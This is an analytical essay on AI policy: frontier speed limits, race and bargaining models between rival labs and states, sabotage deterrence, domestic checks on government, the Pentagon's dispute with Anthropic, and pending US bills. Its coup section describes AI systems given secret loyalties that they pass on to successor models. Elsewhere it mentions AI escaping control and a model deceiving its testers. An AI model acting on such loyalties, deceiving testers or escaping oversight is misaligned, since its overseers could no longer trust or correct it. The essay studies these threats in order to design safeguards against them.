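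The claim that people can now learn enough for a delay to be useful answers half of Collingridge's dilemma. It leaves open whether companies would spend the time on safety, and whether governments could still act on what they learned.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) published an outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

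Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the short wait to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, near the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Both figures are maximums, because researchers could keep using older models to improve AI during each wait.

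Investigators also need time. On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the July break-ins, 36 days after OpenAI revealed them. That is much longer than a 14-day wait but within a 60-day one. Investigating an incident differs from testing a new model, but the comparison suggests that two weeks is too short for outsiders to find and explain a serious problem.

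Even short delays can improve a decision. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, wrote that the government would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It used some of that time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although the number doesn't show how serious they were.

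A fixed wait may end before anyone has learned enough. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose a limit based on evidence, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute goes much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. More than 50,000 people had signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. These conditions suit option value better than a date does, but someone has to judge when companies have met them, and the delay may never end if the judges demand certainty.

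### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan an obvious case. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, while firms making many small custom models can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

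This is a good objection to applying the same rules to every model, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would cover only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A firm that adapts a small model for hospitals wouldn't have to wait. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Exempting small models would reduce the burden on small firms but leave that risk in place.

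A rule that slows everyone at the frontier equally could also help today's leaders by preserving their lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means this as reassurance, but a critic could fairly respond that protecting this advantage is the problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is harmful, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself.

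Amodei can reply that Anthropic is already accepting a disadvantage that its competitors aren't. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but a sincere company can still propose rules that favour it. Karpf's objection is about who decides, and the best answer to it is a law that an independent agency enforces. By early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no such law.

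In September, Sacks told the AI companies that they could agree to slow down on their own but should not ask for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he argued that product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product, already disciplines them. Liability has advantages here, since it needs no new agency and doesn't require regulators to predict which models are dangerous.

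But liability, like other accountability after the fact, fails where nobody can undo the damage, and a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for delay in the cases where keeping options open is most valuable.

### Whether delay helps rivals

Trump rejected the September proposal partly because he worried about giving up America's edge over China. He also said that winning would help address the risks, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Amodei, who shares the worry about China, opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls while seeking safety agreements with Beijing.

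Dan Wang estimates the American lead at six to nine months. If each wait set American companies back by its full length and Chinese companies lost no time, three waits of 60 days would use up six months, and three of 90 days would use up nine. The real loss would probably be smaller, because American researchers would keep working with older models during each wait, and Chinese companies, which learn partly from American ones, might slow down too. Still, losing a few months could matter a great deal if the race were close at the end.

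Trump's claim that winning would reduce the risks is plausible for threats from China, but much less so for the risk that an American company loses control of its own AI, because arriving first would bring that danger sooner.

A company that stops alone faces a similar problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would only "change who the front-runner is". Häggström replies that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. That principle is hard to reject if stopping would delay the disaster, but Anthropic argues that it might not, because a less careful company could take its place. Stopping might also persuade governments and the public that the danger is real, though neither side has good evidence about how large that effect would be.

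### Choices that should be hard to revoke

Being able to reverse a decision helps the decision-maker but can harm everyone who relies on them. A right to a fair trial is worth little if a government can suspend it whenever it wants to imprison an opponent. Germany's post-war constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Its drafters had seen the Nazis use legal procedures to dismantle the previous constitution.

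Arms limits also depend on being hard to reverse. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 short- and intermediate-range missiles. Storing the missiles would have been easier to reverse, but each side would have had to worry that the other could bring them back within days. After the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, both countries could build such missiles again but could not bring back the ones they had destroyed.

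It is dangerous for a state to take a step it cannot undo in exchange for a promise the other side can break. Ukraine sent the last Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in 1996, after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine might not have been able to use or maintain the warheads, but it had given up a bargaining chip that it could not get back.

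Making a decision permanent does little harm when there is little left to learn. In the treaty example, if the chance of a good outcome were above 90%, signing now would be better than waiting, even if waiting would provide perfect evidence. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons without a human decision might meet that standard. Permanent voting rules for digital minds would not, because so much about such minds is still unknown.

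Whether a rule should be revocable also depends on why a later government might revoke it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it would repeal a limit on AI surveillance for a good reason, and a 30% chance that it would do so to hold on to power. If blocking the first kind of repeal would do as much harm as allowing the second, a permanent limit is better than one that can be repealed. A permanent limit might even keep more options open than it closes, because people who can still organise and vote without fear can change most other rules.

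## Why might rivals rush into outcomes that both would rather avoid?

It can be rational to hurry when a rival may act first. In a race, both sides face this pressure, so both can end up taking risks that neither would have taken alone.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

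A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this harms the team only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

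More enmity between teams makes the race less safe because losing hurts more. Adding teams also makes it less safe, because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk from its own recklessness. The race becomes safer when skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
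|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information usually raises the risk because it lets teams see when cutting corners would help them win. If everyone's capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a close race is very dangerous while a wide lead is safe. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low and so is μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. Adding teams can reduce the risk when information is private and μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

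These results depend on the assumptions that safety precautions always slow a team down, that there is only one winner, and that the teams cannot make a deal. If precautions also made AI more useful, teams would have a selfish reason to take them. The model does not include a separate government that could impose a rule on everyone.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with a common limit on research. In its example, three laboratories race from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopted the limit, it would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down. Gan also finds that the White House Accord would not slow the race,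 because its audits leave each company with as much to gain from speed as before.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that the laboratories would race at that speed, so it isn't evidence that companies really are racing that fast. It does give a reason to think that one company's voluntary promise is a poor substitute for a rule that binds them all.

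*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little experimental evidence, linking unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour. But the race was short and stylised, and these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered.

### A promise that the winner can break

If racing is so dangerous, why don't rivals make a deal? The political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may disagree about who is stronger, because each has secrets and a reason to bluff. Or they may have a commitment problem, because at least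 one of them would later have reason to break the settlement.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. In many games, players can deter betrayal by threatening to punish it in the next round, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

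A commitment problem can also arise when one state is about to become much stronger. Suppose two states are competing over something worth 100 in total, of which 10 comes before one of them makes a breakthrough in AI. The other state has a 50% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10% chance after the breakthrough. Each side would lose 20 in a war, whoever won. Fighting now is therefore worth 30 to each, while a permanent equal split would give each 50. But the rising state can't be held to that split. After the breakthrough it could demand everything, because its rival would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. The most the rising state can credibly offer is the first 10, so the declining state attacks to avoid the settlement it would have to accept later, even if it never expects to be invaded.

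A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, would make this problem especially severe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, estimates that a country that builds it alone is more than 50% likely to gain such an advantage. A state that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and allies, but a dominant state could break one without having to worry about those losses.

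Countries can share what the winner gains, even though the prize may seem indivisible because only one country can be first. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over stakes that seem indivisible are really commitment problems too.

### Sharing the prize before the race

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, if each additional gain is worth less to it than the last.

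Suppose each rival values a share at its square root. A sure 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. If two equal rivals compete, each has a 50% chance of winning everything, which is worth 0.5. A sure 25% is also worth 0.5, so each would accept any split that gave it at least 25%.

Unequal rivals could make a deal too. A country with a 70% chance of winning would accept a share of 49% or more, and its rival would accept 9% or more. A risk of disaster makes agreement even easier. If the race had a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that left both with nothing, two equal rivals would each have a 40% chance of winning and would accept as little as 16%.

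Optimism could prevent a deal. If each country thought it had a 75% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56% of what is at stake, and they couldn't both get it. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its chances to get a larger share, and it is harder to judge a rival's algorithms from outside than to count its data centres. This seems to be an argument for more openness, because information helps rivals who can make a deal agree on terms. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model can't bargain. More information may therefore make things worse if talks fail.

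The example also assumes that leaders value power much as most people value money. US government guidance on cost-benefit analysis assumes that the value of extra money falls even faster than the square root implies. But a ruler who mainly wants to dominate might care most about the last part of the prize. If value were the square of the share, two equal rivals would each demand at least 71%, and no split would satisfy both.

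The commitment problem would remain even if the rivals agreed on a split. After the race, the winner could keep everything, which it values at 1, or hand over a quarter and keep a share it values at about 0.87. It would have no selfish reason to share, and nobody could force it to. The deal therefore has to bind both sides before either knows who has won. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others, or using better lie detection to test whether leaders mean to keep their promises. Neither method is ready. Fearon's analysis suggests a more familiar method, in which a rising state gives up some of the sources of its new strength. A country with a lead in AI might share computing power during the race, while its rival could still respond if the sharing stopped.

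### Winning first and negotiating from strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed making the deal later. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that the United States and its allies should build a lead of perhaps two years. They could use part of it for safety, such as by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Once it was clear they would win, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

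Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable because breaking it would be too tempting. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating could not change who was stronger. If a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive, a single secret project could give one side that lead.

The race model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a leader that is far ahead can take more safety precautions. But a lead helps only if its holder uses it for safety, and Dan Wang estimates that the American lead is well short of two years. Trying to widen the lead might also make China try harder.

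*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that the plan assumes China would not start a preventive war before it lost. The plan also assumes that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses, and would care enough about safety to insist on it. The paper adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024), a reply to Aschenbrenner by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, argues that cooperating with China would serve American interests much better.

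Aschenbrenner foresaw the danger of a last-ditch attack, and the offer to China is partly meant to prevent one. The plan's most serious weakness is that the United States would promise non-interference just as it was becoming strong enough to break that promise. Beijing would have little reason to believe the promise unless something other than American goodwill guaranteed it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

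A country that can't trust its rival's promises might threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage it. They could start with secret cyberattacks that disrupted a model's training and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten them whether it obeyed its makers or escaped their control.

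This doesn't rely on the winner's promise, because the threat works before anyone has won. It would also slow both countries down. But Barnett and Scher point out that stability would require each side to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. Their precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's, though North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

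Deterrence could also become more dangerous over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a state could stop them only by threatening missile strikes. Every AI company already has good reasons to improve its security, if only to keep out thieves, so projects could become this resistant even if nobody wanted to weaken deterrence.

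Threatening to bomb a nuclear-armed country may not be credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless, although they think an obvious intelligence explosion could change that. History offers some support for both views. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, even though China had no bomb with which to retaliate.

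Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort and accept that keeping the arrangement stable would take care. They recommend that states say clearly which actions would bring which response, open their data centres to more scrutiny, and build them far from cities. These measures would make an accidental war less likely, but they wouldn't settle when an ordinary training run becomes a bid for dominance. A company might cross that line before its own government noticed.

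### Mutual restraint and the triple risk

Rendall and colleagues' paper, published in October 2026, argues against racing altogether. It describes a triple risk of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI.

The first risk is that the United States might not win, since at most one country can. For the second, the paper draws on research into the causes of war. A race could encourage states to automate their nuclear decisions and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. Leaders who feared that AI could find their nuclear submarines might be quicker to attack, even if the fear was unjustified. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is an obvious place for such a crisis to begin.

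The third risk, misaligned AI, is new. Racing leaves less time to learn how to align AI, takes money and people away from that work, and makes governments more secretive. It also lets the least careful competitor set the level of risk for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They argue that the possible loss is too large to ignore, without claiming that disaster is certain.

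Reducing some of these dangers can increase others. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war to prevent it, but they are also unlikely to prepare for losing control of it. Convincing them of the danger could make them more careful, or it could make them race.

The paper recommends that the United States put safety first, both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking China. The first steps would include bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety and sharing methods for aligning AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so sharing safety methods requires less trust than limiting how fast each side builds AI.

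Still, some safety methods also make AI more useful. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably may prevent accidents, but it would also make the model better at military planning. Governments would therefore have to choose which safety methods to share.

Aschenbrenner's objection that a safety treaty would be too easy to break applies more strongly to limits on development. Rendall and colleagues concede that states might refuse the monitoring such limits would need, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Supporters of restraint can reply that a temporary limit would still buy time, and that the gains from cheating depend on how quickly the other side could find out and catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a smaller share of a safe and much richer world could be worth more than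 the likely winnings from a race. This gives states a reason to want an agreement, though it doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat.

### Are the two governments racing?

American leaders often talk as if they are in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

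The government's actions are less consistent. It has loosened export controls on powerful chips, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed it was in a race with China that would decide the future. Its June order against Anthropic also held back one of the country's leading companies. Private companies still develop most of the AI, with their own money and for their own reasons, so they may be racing one another even if their government isn't racing China.

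There is less evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its "AI Plus" policy is mainly about adoption. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence, but this is a company's ambition rather than a state programme. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of the race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom would profit from it.

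Beijing has also kept out the Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, which would have added roughly a fifth to ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's compute. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably have let them in. Beijing could instead be preparing for a longer contest, in which dependence on American chips would be a weakness.

All this evidence comes from China's public actions, and a secret project might leave few traces. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet shown the level of secrecy and technology control seen in the nuclear arms race. If either government took over its leading laboratories, stopped their researchers publishing and gathered most of the country's best chips into one project, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than any speech.

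On present evidence, the United States and China are competing hard over AI, but it is doubtful that both governments are racing to superintelligence. If Washington acts as though China is racing, however, Beijing may decide that it must race too, and Washington's assumption could become true.

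## Who can check a government's AI decisions from inside the country?

When a government wrongly believes it is in a race, people in its own country may be able to stop it from acting on that belief. They include judges, legislators, voters, and the soldiers, officials and engineers who carry out its orders.

### Why rulers need cooperation

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds got in the soldiers' way, and many soldiers made little effort to get past them. Within about two and a half hours, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

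Soldiers can refuse an order, officials can delay it or resign, and engineers can tell a journalist about it. They often do this without any legal right, and a ruler can't easily tell in advance who will. A ruler who expects too many refusals may never give the order.

Secrets are also harder to keep when more people know them. Suppose an illegal surveillance programme needs 200 people, and each has a 2% chance per year of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that someone exposes it within a year is about 98%. If AI does most of the work and only 10 people remain, the chance falls to about 18%.

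In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its mass surveillance. That August the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would cut its system administrators by about 90% and automate their work, partly to prevent leaks, Reuters reported. He wanted to protect legitimate secrets, but the change would also leave fewer people able to expose wrongdoing.

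Human refusal to follow orders isn't always good for democracy. Generals have overthrown many elected governments, and officials sometimes obstruct lawful policies they dislike. AI that reliably obeyed the law could prevent both. The danger comes from AI that obeys one person or a small group.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group that controls enough capable AI could seize power without the broad support that past coups needed. They identify three risk factors.

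Leaders might openly deploy AI that is loyal to them personally. In an army, this would remove soldiers' power to refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues want rules that bar government AI from serving partisan interests and prevent any one official from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised system would not determine whether a coup succeeds.

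Someone might instead plant a secret loyalty in an AI during training, and the AI could pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build. Company executives and engineers pose this threat as much as politicians do. The proposed defences are outside audits, better security against insiders, and public rules for how models should behave.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If a few people had far better AI than everyone else, it could help them plan as a huge expert staff would. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups. Legislators' staff and auditors could then use AI as good as the executive's. Wider access makes theft and misuse more likely, however, so the choice of how many groups to include has to balance that risk against the benefit of better oversight.

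Most of these safeguards depend on the cooperation of the people they would restrain. A president would have to limit his own control of military AI, and a company would have to let outsiders inspect its training. They may accept such limits more readily now, while nobody knows who would benefit from their absence.

Davidson and colleagues advise against putting all frontier development into one government project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but proposes safeguards in case it does. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to block the training of new models or the expansion of their permissions. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Staff could also raise objections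 through a channel that had to resolve them, and a surrogate would argue the case to keep the objector anonymous.

A secret project would employ few people, so this design gives some of them formal power to make up for their small number. The design would work only if the board stayed independent. If a president filled the board with loyalists, outsiders might not find out for years.

### American checks and what weakens them

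Congress can pass laws, withhold money and order witnesses to testify, but on AI it has mostly asked questions. After the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, a bipartisan group of House members asked what standards and evidence the department had used, and requested an answer by June 26, according to Sam Liccardo's office. On August 4, more than seven weeks after the order, five senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging models, according to Mark Warner's office (2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Kirsten Gillibrand's office, the senators, including Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, also asked which legal powers the administration intended to use and which officials made these decisions.

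Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

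Elections can revive oversight even when they don't produce new laws. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicts many more hearings and subpoenas. Both parties were already questioning Nvidia in early December about the diversion of its chips to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. Voters have less influence over a second-term president because they can punish only his party.

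Courts can strike down an unlawful decision, but only if someone sues and shows that it harmed them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had monitored them. They had little hope of proving it because the programme was secret. Four months later, Snowden's leak allowed civil-liberties groups to challenge another programme, which collected Americans' phone records in bulk. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised that programme, and Congress voted to end it within a month.

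The press, the courts and Congress all contributed to that result, but only because one contractor, Edward Snowden, had leaked classified documents. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

Congress has tried to provide safer ways for information to get out. In 1978 it created inspectors general, independent investigators with access to their agencies' files. A president who dismisses one must give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. A federal judge ruled in September that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

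Their removal also makes whistleblower law less useful, because intelligence staff who want legal protection must generally report to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Some American whistleblower rules protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but an engineer who has found signs that a model might be deceiving its testers may not be able to show one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

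Emergency powers let a president act before these institutions can respond. The Defense Production Act, for instance, allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the act, read literally, might let a president direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train frontier models, although whether this would work without Congress or the courts is disputed. Courts have resisted emergency action before. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman eight weeks after he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

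Judges have fewer grounds for overturning export controls, because Congress exempted these controls from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

A voluntary deal between the government and an AI company may never reach a court, because a company that has agreed has little reason to sue and its customers may not know what it agreed to. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this amounted to government approval of a public release, even though OpenAI had formally agreed to wait.

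The White House Accord, which the companies signed in September, has the same weakness. Two weeks earlier, a coalition warned senators in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

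The hardest test of these checks so far began in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to accept those terms, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

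On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the government exclude suppliers that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage, and it had usually been reserved for foreign companies. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

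The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court, so Anthropic sued in both. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

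The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. This is close to a defeat for Anthropic, since a single valid designation shuts it out of the work that designation covers. The case also shows how slow courts can be, as the appeals court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's announcement. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times as fast, a delay that long would span nearly six years of progress at today's pace.

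Still, the courts examined the government's motives, which neither Congress nor the public could easily have done. The courts had that chance because Anthropic had openly refused the terms and could afford to sue. If a company had quietly accepted them, there would have been no court case or public debate.

But companies are an unreliable check. The government found another supplier the same day, and every other company could see from the designation what might happen if it refused. Anthropic is also unelected, and the Pentagon can reasonably worry about depending on AI whose behaviour its maker can change. Davidson and colleagues warn about this danger when they discuss secret loyalties. Congress could have settled the dispute by passing a law on how the military may use AI for surveillance and weapons, but it passed none, so a contract negotiation decided the matter.

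### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Hashim and colleagues compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Powers over companies | Who tests models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (bipartisan House discussion draft) | Set binding safety standards, block releases, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |
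| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill) | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

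All three bills give these powers to the department that sent Anthropic the June order, and the president can dismiss its secretary. A law would still be an improvement if it set a standard a judge could apply. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs's office promises due process and describes the emergency power as limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A company could at least argue in court that its model posed no such danger.

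The July version of the FRONTIER Act is an example of a bill that neglects the officials who would run it. It would have put a new Under Secretary for AI Security in charge of making the rules and licensing the verification organisations, according to Lori Trahan's office (2026). The Commerce Secretary would have appointed this person, although presidents normally appoint under secretaries with the Senate's consent. An under secretary appointed this way may find it hard to contradict the secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office. Yet the Commerce Secretary could have suspended models that companies used only internally. According to BillTrack50's summary, that version would also have blocked some state laws, which would have removed another check.

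Accountability also depends on who does the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would both gather the evidence about a model and decide whether to block it. That should make it harder for companies to hide problems, but an official who wanted to punish a company would also control much of the evidence. Independent testers could contradict both the companies and Commerce, as long as neither could easily replace them. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Any of the bills would be safer if it also required officials to give their evidence to a court and the relevant committees within days of an emergency order.

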